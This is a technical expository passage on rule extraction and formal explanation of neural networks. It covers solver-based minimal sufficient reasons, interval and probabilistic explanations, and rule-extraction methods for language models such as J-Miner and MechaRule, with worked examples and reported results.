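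Units with other constants cannot be read this way. For example, suppose a unit has three inputs of weight 1 and a constant of −1. For inputs of 0 or 1, it is on when at least two of the three are true, so it is neither a simple "and" nor a simple "or". *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) handles such units by splitting them into pairs and keeping the closest formula. One candidate for this unit is "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃", which is wrong when only x₁ and x₂ are true. It matches the unit on seven of the eight input combinations, so Leandro's similarity score for it would be e^(−1/8), or about 0.88. The result for this unit is an approximation, like those from earlier extraction methods.

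Leandro also extends the approach to deeper networks with *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that adds the two has two inputs, both with weight 1, so it is a clean "and" if its constant is −1 and a clean "or" if it is 0, whatever the layer computes. If the layer is unreadable, however, one side of that "and" or "or" is unreadable too.

The main practical problem is getting the weights to reach whole numbers. Leandro compared three training methods on six small datasets, with ten runs each. When the first method succeeds, it often finds exact formulas, but on a breast cancer dataset its weights never reached whole numbers, so it produced no formula. The other two methods always reach whole numbers. One of them tends to leave many connections in place, so its units need the approximate reading. The other removes so many connections that on five of the six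 datasets the network gave the same output for every case, which made it readable but useless.

Accuracy fell sharply. On a heart disease dataset, the three methods averaged 57.0, 60.7 and 60.0 per cent. Calling every patient healthy would also score 60.7 per cent, because 37 of the 61 patients in the test set were healthy. Some runs did much better, and the best formula that Leandro reports was right 85 per cent of the time using only five of the 22 inputs.

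Leandro names only one formula as fully exact. It comes from MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots, and has an accuracy of 97.2 per cent:

*not (body shape or jacket colour).*

The formula cannot be understood as printed, because it doesn't state which shape or which colour. The task's published definition suggests the answer: a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. The formula evidently captures the first half of this definition. Leandro attributes the 2.8 per cent error rate to noise in the data, but robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, which only the second half covers, make up 12 of the 432 test cases, also 2.8 per cent. The formula can therefore match the network exactly and still describe only part of the class.

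The heart disease formula also meets the conditions for an exact reading, judging by the weights Leandro prints. It classifies a patient as diseased if neither of two descriptions fits. The first is low blood pressure, little change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, and no narrowed vessels. The second is a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels, and chest pain not of the "asymptomatic" type. Leandro suggests that any clinician could check the formula.

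The formula's wording is misleading, although its arithmetic is easy to check. A patient might have no narrowed vessels, with "low blood pressure" and "little change in the signal" each true to degree 0.6. All three parts of the first description are then more true than false, so a clinician would probably say that it fits and that the patient is healthy. In Łukasiewicz logic, however, the description is true only to degree 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If "low maximum heart rate" is also true to degree 0.2, the second description is true to degree 0.2 at most. The formula then gives at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the network classifies the patient as diseased.

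## Can a rule be guaranteed to hold for the network?

TELL and Łukasiewicz networks have exact rules because designers restrict the networks before training. For an ordinary network, a program can sometimes prove that a rule about a particular output has no exceptions. It translates the network's arithmetic into a list of conditions and uses a *solver*, software that searches for values satisfying such conditions, to look for an input that breaks the rule. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule is true of every input, including untested ones.

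### Minimal sufficient reasons

Let x be a case with inputs x₁ to xₙ, and let N(x) be the network's output for it. A set R of inputs is a *sufficient reason* for this output if

N(x′) = N(x) for every possible input x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in R.

The values of the inputs in R guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. The reason is *minimal* if no smaller set within R is also sufficient. Every output has at least one minimal reason, because the full list of facts is always sufficient and a program can remove facts from it until removing any other would break the guarantee.

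A minimal reason is not always the smallest one. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives the example of a program that decides university admissions. The program admits an applicant who has work experience and good grades, passed the entrance exam and is applying for the first time. Work experience and good grades together are a minimal reason for the decision. Work experience, passing the exam and applying for the first time are also a minimal reason, because dropping any of these three facts would remove the guarantee of admission.

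A sufficient reason supplies both the rule and the cause in a deductive explanation. The rule is that every input with certain values gets a certain output, and the cause is that this case has those values. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) draws the same distinction, treating the guarantee as a property of the whole classifier and the presence of the values as a property of the case.

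The term "abductive explanation", the formal literature's name for a minimal sufficient reason, goes back to Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018). *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* treats the search for such a reason as an abduction problem in the logician's sense. Given a theory and an observation, one looks for hypotheses that are consistent with the theory and, together with it, entail the observation. Here the theory is the network, the observation is its output, and the hypotheses are facts about the case. The search runs backwards from the output, as in Peirce's abduction. In Peirce's example, however, the reasoner ends with a guess about where some beans came from. This program chooses only among facts already known about the case, so the argument from network and facts to output is a deduction.

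### Freeing one input at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimal reason by deletion:

1. Write the network as a list of constraints.
2. Fix every input at its value in the case.
3. Free one input, so that it can take any value in its range, and ask the solver for an input that matches the remaining facts but gets a different output.
4. If there is none, leave the input free. Otherwise, fix it again.
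5. Do the same for each of the other inputs. The facts still fixed at the end are a minimal sufficient reason.

One pass through the inputs is enough. Freeing more inputs can only add counterexamples, so an input that the program had to keep early on would still be necessary later.

The constraints have to capture units that replace negative totals with zero. For each unit, the program introduces two numbers that cannot be negative, y and s, and a switch z that is 0 or 1:

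w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b = y − s

if z = 1, then y = 0; if z = 0, then s = 0.

The unit's activation is y. A total of 7 gives y = 7 and s = 0, while a total of −4 gives y = 0 and s = 4. Apart from the switches, everything is ordinary linear arithmetic, which solvers for *mixed integer linear programming* handle well. The switches make the problem hard because every hidden unit can double the number of combinations, as in an exact tree.

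The loan network, which approves when 3J + 3M + 2S − 3D ≥ 5, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose an applicant has a steady job, no missed payments, savings and no large debt, and the program tests the facts in that order.

| Input to free | Lowest possible total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 5, approve | leave free |
| No missed payments | 2, refuse | fix again |
| Savings | 3, refuse | fix again |
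| No large debt | 2, refuse | fix again |

The reason is "no missed payments, savings and no large debt". The program drops whichever fact it tests first and keeps the other three, so this applicant has four minimal reasons of three facts each. These are the four rules that the search through the weights produced. An applicant with a job, no missed payments, no savings and no large debt has only one minimal reason, the three favourable facts. The lack of savings never helps, and losing any of the other three facts would reduce the total from 6 to 3.

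Refusals also have guaranteed reasons, but a guaranteed reason for an output doesn't tell a person how to change it. The applicant who was refused because of a large debt, according to the bank's handbook, also had no job and no savings, though no missed payments. This refusal has three minimal reasons: no job and no savings, no job and a large debt, or no savings and a large debt. Each one guarantees a refusal, but an applicant given only the second might pay off the debt and be refused again, because the first would still apply. To get the loan, the applicant would have to make two of the three possible changes, so that none of the reasons applied.

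### From intervals to solvers

In 1994, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* proved rules about networks by *validity interval analysis*, which gives each unit a range that its activation must lie in. To test a rule, the program restricts the inputs to the rule's conditions and the output to the opposite of the rule's conclusion, as a counterexample would require. It then narrows the ranges by working repeatedly forwards and backwards through the layers. If the ranges contradict each other, there is no counterexample and the rule holds.

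The network that takes income and debt in thousands approves an applicant if the income above 30, minus twice the debt above 10, is at least 5. One possible rule is that it approves everyone with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 12. For these applicants, the income unit is at least 10 and the debt unit is at most 2, so the total is at least 10 − 2 × 2 = 6. A refusal would require a total below 5, which is a contradiction, so the rule is true. In deeper networks, the analysis can miss a contradiction because it treats each layer separately, so it may fail to prove a true rule, but it never proves a false one.

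Thrun found rules by starting from a single case and widening its ranges in small steps, with a proof at each step. The test network had learned how a robot arm moves, and the question was which joint angles keep the arm from hitting the table. One case, which had limits above and below on each of five angles, grew into a rule with only two limits:

*If the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, the position is safe.*

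This rule covered 17 per cent of all positions, but later rules covered much less. The first 10 rules covered 30 per cent, the first 1,000 covered 62 per cent, and the first 10,000 covered 84 per cent. Each rule describes a box, but the border between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space up to it. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rule sets would ever exist for arbitrary networks, and wrote that the networks "are their own best description".

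Shih and colleagues explained one output at a time rather than trying to cover every case. They worked with Bayesian classifiers instead of neural networks and converted each one into a diagram of yes/no tests. A program can use this diagram to work out every minimal reason for an output. One classifier guessed the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. Its output for one Republican had 30 minimal reasons, and the two shortest listed nine votes each. The conversion is NP-hard, and the diagram can become exponentially large.

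Ignatiev and colleagues avoided the diagram by calling a solver for each case, which made the approach practical for small neural networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On twelve tables of data with 9 to 32 inputs, a reason took less than a second to find on average and contained about 60 per cent of the facts. For the same Republican, reasons from four separately trained networks listed only three to five votes. But in nine of the twelve tables, at least one case needed every fact, so its rule applies to no case that differs from it in any way.

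Images were harder to explain. For networks that told two handwritten digits apart, a reason took 53 seconds to find on average and contained about 500 of the 784 pixels (64 per cent). When the program tested pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, it dropped those at the top of the picture from the reason and kept those at the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues call this reason "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but concede that it gives no reasonable hint of why the picture shows a 1. Testing the pixels far from the centre first gave a different reason, and testing the dark pixels first gave another.

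Because all of these reasons are correct, better sampling cannot remove the disagreement between them, unlike the disagreement between repeated runs of Anchors or LORE. Someone has to choose the order in which the inputs are tested, and this choice affects which inputs the reason mentions, because the input tested first stays in the reason only if every sufficient reason contains it. A bank that preferred not to mention a fact could test it first and still give the applicant a true and guaranteed reason.

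### What a guarantee costs

Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so each call to the solver may take a very long time. Deletion needs one call per input. Another method described in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* uses binary search to find the next input that must stay, and its number of calls grows with the length of the longest reason times the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 784 pixels the logarithm is about 10, so a reason of 20 pixels would take roughly 200 calls, while a reason of 500 pixels would take roughly 5,000, far more than the 784 calls needed for deletion.

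Finding the *smallest* reason is harder still. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in a class one level above NP. The program has to find a set of facts with no counterexample, and even if a solver could check each set instantly, there might be exponentially many to try. Ignatiev and colleagues use counterexamples to reduce the number. Each counterexample differs from the case in certain facts, and every sufficient reason must include at least one of them. The program lists these facts for each counterexample it finds, then tries the smallest set that includes at least one fact from every list. This method found the smallest reasons for nine of the twelve tables, but they were shorter than the ordinary minimal ones by at most two facts on average. For the digit images, it found none within an hour.

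In *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025) gave the solver the same kind of problem with a more compact set of constraints, using one fewer variable and one fewer constraint for each hidden unit. On networks with two hidden layers of 20 units and 9 to 32 inputs, preparing the constraints took up to 18 per cent less time. Finding a reason took about as long as before, averaging 0.25 to 11.4 seconds depending on the data.

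*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) splits the range of an input in half and runs the solver on each half. Within one half, some units may always be on or always off, so they need no switches. Splitting the range does not change the reasons. The table gives the total time in seconds for a fixed set of cases, on networks with 16 units per layer.

| Data | Hidden layers | No inputs split | Three inputs split |
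|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| Australian credit | 3 | 150 | 153 |
| Australian credit | 4 | 6,156 | 3,867 |
| Heart disease | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Heart disease | 3 | 70 | 59 |
| Heart disease | 4 | 3,318 | 1,974 |

Splitting cut the time for the deepest networks by up to 40 per cent on one dataset but increased it on two of the other three. Going from 32 to 64 hidden units had a much larger effect, multiplying the time without splitting by about 190 for the credit data and 340 for the heart disease data.

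Restricting the network's design helps more. An additive network passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the number of solver calls then grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and each call involves one of the small networks. The same paper reports that such proofs for networks in general do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, and that even a proof depends somewhat on the solver software, because solvers work with numerical tolerances and time limits.

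### From exact values to ranges

Minimal sufficient reasons suit yes/no facts better than numbers. Suppose the income and debt network is given an applicant who earns 50 and owes 12. The total is 20 − 4 = 16, and the network approves. Neither fact alone guarantees approval, so the only minimal reason is "an income of exactly 50 and a debt of exactly 12", which is true but applies to almost nobody else.

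*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* describes *interval explanations*, which replace exact values with ranges. The program widens one range as far as the solver can prove that the classification stays the same, then moves on to the next. Starting with income gives the rule "an income of at least 39 and a debt of at most 12", while starting with debt gives "an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 17.5". Inputs that are widened earlier usually get wider ranges.

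A more general form, the *space explanation*, allows formulas that relate several inputs. For this applicant, one such formula is "a debt of at least 10, and an income that exceeds twice the debt by at least 15". It covers someone who earns 60 and owes 20, whom the other two rules miss. A program can derive such formulas from the solver's proof that no counterexample exists. They follow the network's boundary much more closely than boxes do, but according to the survey, they can be harder to understand.

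### Guarantees for similar inputs only

Most results on image networks concern a weaker guarantee. A *distance-limited* reason only has to hold for inputs that differ from the case by at most a chosen amount ε, usually measured separately for each feature. This makes the solver's search much smaller.

For the same network and applicant, the choice of ε can change what the reason contains. For the applicant who earns 50 and owes 12, an ε of 2 gives an empty reason, because the network approves everyone whose income and debt are both within 2 of these figures. With an ε of 10, the reason is the debt alone. Without a limit, it is income and debt. The length of a distance-limited reason therefore depends on ε as well as on the network.

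*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by merging units that behave alike. The smaller network outputs ranges wide enough to include everything the original could output, so a reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. When the proof fails, the program runs the suspected counterexample through the original network. If the output changes, the pixel stays in the reason. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. The average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

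*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately cannot justify this, because inputs that can be freed alone may not be free to vary together. For the loan applicant with four favourable facts, any one fact can be freed, but no two can be freed together. The program therefore estimates the most that each input could take away from the network's margin, and frees a group only if the total does not exceed the margin. In the loan network the margin is 8 − 5 = 3, and the four facts could take away 3, 3, 2 and 3, so only one can be freed. In a deep network these figures are cautious estimates, so the program may keep a pixel that it could have freed. The reason is still certain to be sufficient, but it may not be minimal. An exact solver can shorten it afterwards.

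The table compares this method with VeriX+, an earlier program that uses an exact solver throughout. It gives the average number of pixels in a reason and the time to find it on a laptop-class processor. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image.

| Network | VeriX+ | Estimates only | Estimates, then exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain layers | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
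| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, plain layers | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

The estimates alone gave shorter reasons than the exact program for three of the four networks. This can happen because VeriX+ finds a reason from which no pixel can be removed, but not necessarily the smallest one, and the reason's length depends on the order in which the pixels are checked. As Boumazouza and colleagues point out, choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation was meant to show.

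These times look much better than the 53 seconds of 2018, but the rules guarantee much less. For digits, ε was 0.05 on a scale where black is usually 0 and white is 1, so a pixel outside the reason may turn from black to almost black, but not to grey or white. The rule covers only near-copies of one picture, not a 7 in someone else's handwriting, so it is hardly a general law in Hempel's sense.

### Guarantees with high probability

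Allowing some exceptions can also shorten a reason. A *probabilistic* reason requires only that the output stay the same for a chosen share of the possible inputs, such as 95 per cent. The anchors method is similar, but it estimates this share from samples. The earlier rule "a steady job and no missed payments" uses two facts, where a full guarantee needs three, and has a precision of 75 per cent when all kinds of applicant are equally common.

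If a rule holds for only a percentage of cases, the output doesn't follow from the rule and the cause. For example, a network that approves 75 per cent of applicants of a certain kind could still refuse a particular applicant of that kind.

The simple deletion procedure also loses its justification, because dropping a fact can make a rule *more* reliable. Suppose the rule for the applicant with a job, no missed payments, no savings and no large debt must be right at least 75 per cent of the time. Dropping "no large debt" first leaves a rule that is right only half the time, so the program must keep that fact. But once the program has dropped "no savings", it can drop "no large debt" too, because the remaining rule is right exactly 75 per cent of the time. A single pass may therefore keep facts that the program could have dropped later.

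A reason that passes a sampling test is often not sufficient. Bassan and colleagues ran Anchors on 100 images from each of three collections. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its reasons were sufficient for only 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, which are small photographs of animals and vehicles.

### Inputs that cannot occur

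A full guarantee covers every combination of input values, including combinations that never occur, so a reason may contain facts that only rule out impossible cases. In images of digits, almost every way of filling in the pixels that the reason leaves free looks like random noise. The reason must fix enough pixels to keep the output the same for all of these images.

A program can address this objection by restricting the inputs it considers. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, adapt the definition to cover only inputs that satisfy given constraints. They also show how to reduce the constrained problem to the unconstrained one, so that existing software can solve it. The solver ignores any counterexample that breaks a constraint.

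Suppose that nobody with savings ever has a large debt, because they would use the savings to pay it off. For the loan applicant with four favourable facts, "a steady job and savings" is now a sufficient reason, because savings imply no large debt and the total is therefore at least 3 + 2 = 5. "No missed payments and savings" is sufficient in the same way. Two of the minimal reasons now have two facts instead of three. The third, "a steady job, no missed payments and no large debt", is unchanged because it doesn't mention savings.

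The guarantee now holds only if the constraint does. If someone applies with a job, savings, missed payments and a large debt, the total is 2 and the network rejects the application, although the rule predicts approval. Some constraints are safe because they follow from what the inputs mean. For example, nobody has held a job for longer than they have been alive. The constraint about savings is only a regularity among the bank's customers, so relying on it again produces rules that describe the customers instead of the network. Nobody knows how to write down the constraint that an image must look like handwriting. A second network could learn to recognise such images, but the solver would then have to analyse both networks, and the guarantee would depend on the second one's accuracy.

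## Can rules be extracted from language models?

A loan network receives named facts, which a rule can use as its conditions. A language model receives text, which it splits into *tokens* (words or parts of words). It represents each token by a long list of activations, and every layer updates these lists using the activations of other tokens as well as the token's own. Single words make poor conditions for rules because their effect depends on the words around them. For example, a film review that contains "bad" may call the film "not bad". A program therefore has to find suitable conditions before it can extract a rule, and recent methods look for them among the activations.

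A unit-by-unit search of a language model is not feasible. Such searches already worked poorly on networks of a few hundred units, and Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, has about 43,000 activations per token even counting only the outputs of one type of layer. Researchers therefore explain only a single component or a model's decisions on one narrow task, such as recognising spam.

### Activations as conditions

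Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, turn individual activations into conditions. They studied DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, in a version that sorts Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each activation and each emotion, their program looks for the cut-off t that best separates posts with that emotion from the rest. It measures the separation by

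purity(t) = share of the emotion's posts with an activation of at least t + share of other posts with an activation below t.

An activation that separates the emotion perfectly has a purity of 2, and one unrelated to the emotion has a purity of about 1. The program keeps the 15 purest activations for each emotion and treats "this activation is at least t" as a condition. It then records which conditions hold for each post, and a decision tree condenses these patterns into short rules.

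Rules based on the first layer classified 39 per cent of posts correctly. Rules based on the sixth and last layer classified 80.58 per cent correctly, compared with 80.59 per cent for the model. There were 114 rules for the last layer, with an average of about four to six conditions each. Similar accuracy does not make these rules faithful to the model. If the rules and the model were wrong about entirely different posts, fidelity would be only 61 per cent. Rules about the last layer also leave most of the computation unexplained, because the activations they refer to already depend on the five earlier layers.

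Geng and colleagues gave the conditions readable names by masking words in the posts and noting which words, when masked, made a rule stop applying. For the main sadness rule, these were mostly words such as "the" and "of" in the first layer, and words such as "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare" in the last. The keywords identified sad posts with an F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a published dictionary of emotional words. However, a list of words that matter in some posts does not define the condition, and the keywords probably capture only part of what the activations respond to.

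### J-Miner

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, start with conditions that have names. Their main experiments used a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, which they trained separately on six yes/no tasks. J-Miner extracts a rule from each trained classifier in four steps:

1. For each token, convert the activations in the later layers into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The three words with the highest scores count as active.
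2. Treat a word as active for the whole text if it is active at any token in any of these layers. Leave out the task's own labels, such as "spam", and words that are active in fewer than 3 per cent of texts.
3. Compare how often each remaining word is active when the classifier answers yes and when it answers no. Keep the 16 words with the largest difference.
4. Treat these words as yes/no variables and fit a rule to the classifier's decisions.

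To choose its next word, a language model turns its last layer's activations into a score for every word. For the conversion in the first step, J-Miner applies the same calculation to earlier layers, after a correction that estimates how their activations usually affect the last layer.

The third step favours words that would make good rules by themselves. Suppose "click" is active in 90 per cent of the messages that the classifier labels spam and in 10 per cent of the others. The rule "spam if 'click' is active" matches the classifier on 90 per cent of each group. In general, if the two rates differ by Δ, the best rule using only that variable has a match rate of (1 + Δ)/2, averaged over the two groups. Here Δ is 0.8, which gives 0.9.

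Gao and colleagues fitted two forms of rule. A *scorecard* has the same form as the loan network, with a weight for each active variable and a threshold for the total. A *logical rule* joins up to five conditions with "and", "or" and "not". For comparison, they fitted scorecards to 16 words that occur in the texts. The table gives the percentage fidelity of each rule on new texts.

| Task | Scorecard, 1 variable | Scorecard, 16 variables | Logical rule | 16 literal words |
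|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Formality | 83.3 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 78.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 76.0 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| Toxic comments | 77.8 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 61.0 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 66.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 71.7 |

Always giving the more common answer would score between 50 and 57 per cent, so a single variable is informative for most tasks, though barely for sarcasm. The logical rules do nearly as well as the scorecards with far fewer conditions. The approach also worked on five other models with up to about 4 billion parameters, where 16 variables gave a fidelity of 77 to 94 per cent on four of the tasks.

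The rules were much less faithful when the classifier was wrong. It misclassified 281 of the new texts. The 16-variable scorecards gave the same wrong answer for 186 of them (66.2 per cent), so J-Miner's rules cannot explain the other third of the errors. The literal-word scorecards gave the same wrong answer for 50.9 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

Gao and colleagues also kept the same 16 variables but fitted the weights to the true answers instead of the classifier's. These scorecards reproduced 63.7 per cent of the classifier's errors and had an average fidelity of 88.7 per cent, almost the same as before, so fitting the weights to the classifier's decisions added very little. Most of what the rules capture about the classifier must come from the variables, which J-Miner extracts from the classifier's activations and selects using its decisions.

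### A variable called "amazing"

One tweet reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", and the classifier correctly labels it negative. The active variables include "bad", "worse" and "amazing", although only "bad" appears in the tweet. "Amazing" is active at "soooo" and has a positive weight in the scorecard, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it, so the rule gives the right output.

Someone who saw "amazing" in this explanation might think that the model had misread the tweet as partly favourable. Perhaps the variable responds to strong feeling of any kind, but we can't tell from its name, which is only the word that scored highly when J-Miner converted the activations. The word "not" in the logical rules is similarly easy to misunderstand. "Not bad" means that "bad" was never among the three top-scoring words, but the text may still contain criticism.

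This tweet is typical. On average, a variable's name appeared in the text in only 9.8 per cent of the cases where the variable was active. When Gao and colleagues excluded the cases where the name appeared and refitted the scorecards, fidelity hardly changed, at 88.6 per cent. When they kept only those cases, it fell to 63.3 per cent. The variables are therefore useful mainly because they detect more than the words that name them.

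The names also depend on the conversion method. On four tasks, leaving out the correction for earlier layers raised the average fidelity from 89.9 to 90.8 per cent, but only 24 of the 64 variables had complete English words as names, compared with 63 with the correction. The other 40 had names such as word fragments or Arabic and Chinese characters. A rule can evidently predict an English-language classifier's output very well even if most English speakers could not read the rule's conditions.

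A rule can have high fidelity even when the stated facts are false. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict from the text which of the 16 variables were active, then applied the original scorecard to its predictions. One version of this model was also trained on the classifier's outputs. It got at least one variable wrong for 83 per cent of texts, yet fidelity rose from 88.8 to 93.3 per cent, because its errors tended to make the scorecard agree with the classifier.

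### Testing a cause by intervention

If two facts always occur together, as a steady job and savings did in the earlier bank records, a rule can have perfect fidelity even if it is based on the wrong one. An *intervention* separates them by changing only the supposed cause and running the network again. If the output does not change as the rule predicts, the supposed cause did not matter in this case.

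Gao and colleagues tried a version of this test on text. They took the active variable with the largest weight, deleted the words at which it was active, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction that the scorecard predicted. It did in 61 per cent of cases on average, compared with 48 per cent when they deleted the same number of words at random. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was active at the words "dark" and "shameless", and deleting them changed the classification to non-toxic. But this also switched off three other variables, so the experiment cannot show that "hate" was responsible. The test gives the rules only modest support, and supports the choice of words better than the choice of variables.

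A researcher can avoid this problem by changing a single activation instead of the text. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) does this with a method called MechaRule. The method finds activations that a model depends on for a task, and learns a rule for when the model depends on each one. In the arithmetic experiments, three language models added, subtracted, multiplied and divided whole numbers below 300.

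MechaRule first learns rules that predict which problems the model will solve. A language model proposes conditions for these rules, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". Each rule splits the problems into those that meet its conditions and those that do not. MechaRule then *ablates* activations by replacing them with average values while the model writes its answer, and counts how many answers change in each group.

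Ablating every activation separately would take too long, so the program starts by ablating large groups. If ablating a group changes too few answers, the program discards the group. Otherwise, it divides the group in half and tests both halves. Finding one influential activation among 1,024 takes 21 tests, provided its effect can still be detected when larger groups are ablated. An activation counts as influential if, allowing for sampling error, ablating it could change at least 20 per cent of the answers on either side of the split.

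Finally, for each influential activation, the program learns a rule that predicts which answers will change when that activation is ablated. To pass, a rule must apply to at least 0.5 per cent of cases, and its predictions on new problems must have a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual changes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Problems solved | Influential activations | With a passing rule |
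|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

Across all settings, including a second task, MechaRule found 1,749 influential activations and a passing rule for 399 of them. The experiments indicate that the other 1,350 matter but provide no reliable rule for when they do.

Sovrano and colleagues tested how much the initial split contributes. When they shuffled the labels before learning the rules that split the cases, only 124 activations received a passing rule. When they instead split the cases by the similarity of the model's activations, without any rule, 342 did. The initial rules help, but most of the results do not depend on them.

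The group search misses some activations. Sovrano and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search for one split per model. On arithmetic, the group search found 456 of the 596 activations whose ablation made right answers wrong, including the 89 strongest, with at most about 4 per cent of the work. It found only 24 of the 207 whose ablation made wrong answers right. Ablating hundreds of activations together rarely corrects a mistake, even if ablating one of them would.

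Interventions also have limits as evidence. Ablating a single activation in an early layer of Qwen2-7B left at most 3 per cent of the answers correct on either side of the split, all of which had been correct before. The model clearly needs this activation, but that does not explain how it answers a particular sum. Rules for when an activation matters are more informative because they have to predict which answers will stay correct. The results also depend on the replacement values. When Sovrano and colleagues used values that had occurred in the model instead of averages, the number of activations with a rule in Qwen2-7B fell from 135 to 50, counting rules of any quality. Finally, an ablation can show that the model needs an activation, but not that the activation is enough to produce the answer.

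MechaRule's rules are not quite deductive explanations of the model's answers either. Suppose a rule states that ablating a certain activation changes the answer whenever the first number is divisible by 3. For the problem 27 + 15, we can deduce from this rule that the ablation will change the answer, but not that the answer is 42. The rule identifies an activation that the model's answer to this problem depends on, but doesn't explain what that activation contributes.

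### Rules for attention features

An *attention layer* lets a language model combine information from different places in a text. It consists of several *heads*. For each token, each head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones, using its own weights, which add up to 1. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that describe the output of each head in GPT-2 small, an early language model. A program first rewrote each output as a combination of a few *features*, which are recurring patterns of activation.

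Researchers usually interpret a feature inductively, by reading texts in which it is strongly active. Friedman and colleagues instead used the model's weights to calculate which pairs of tokens make a feature active. One feature in the first layer follows the rule "active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier". Another is active at "com" if "://" came earlier, which suggests that it detects web addresses.

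The second feature has an exception. It is suppressed if "twitter" also appears, because "twitter" attracts attention that would otherwise go to "://". In GPT-2 small, "://" contributes 0.119 to this feature and "twitter" contributes −0.007. The total would be 0.119 if all the attention went to "://", but only 0.5 × 0.119 − 0.5 × 0.007 = 0.056 if half of it went to "twitter". Someone who read only texts that strongly activate the feature would see many web addresses and might never notice that Twitter's were missing.

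Friedman and colleagues tested such exceptions by taking texts that activated a feature in the first layer and inserting the suppressing word at the beginning, up to four times. On average, the feature became less active with each copy. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had an exception of this kind. Other features depended on counts, such as one that was more active the more often the word "games" had appeared.

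For most features, about 100 of the simple two-token rules gave a fairly good description, but the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was somewhat easy, because it compared texts in which the feature was most active with random texts in which it was inactive, and included few near misses. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the program looked for 2,048 features in each, so at 100 rules per feature, a full description would contain about 29 million rules. These rules would describe only when the features are active, not what the model does with them.

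### Recovering a whole program

A short description can sometimes cover the whole computation of a very small model trained on a single task. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate such models into RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a language model, such as collecting information from earlier tokens. The translation is exact if the step that rescales the model's activations can be replaced by a simpler one. The program is usually far too long to read, so a second procedure removes every part that does not affect the outputs. Huang and colleagues count the shortened program as faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model for at least 90 per cent of inputs.

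One four-layer model had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its exact translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, and the shortened version had three. The short program calculates how often each character has occurred and chooses the most frequent one. It can be this short because its programming language has an operation that works like counting. A list of ordinary if-then rules for the same task would be very long, just as DeepRED needed 128 rules for parity.

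The method worked only for models that had learned a general procedure. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which a model could handle the longer inputs, and on 9 of 14 artificial languages. It failed for every model that could not handle the longer inputs. Those models may rely on many special cases, in which case no short program would describe them.

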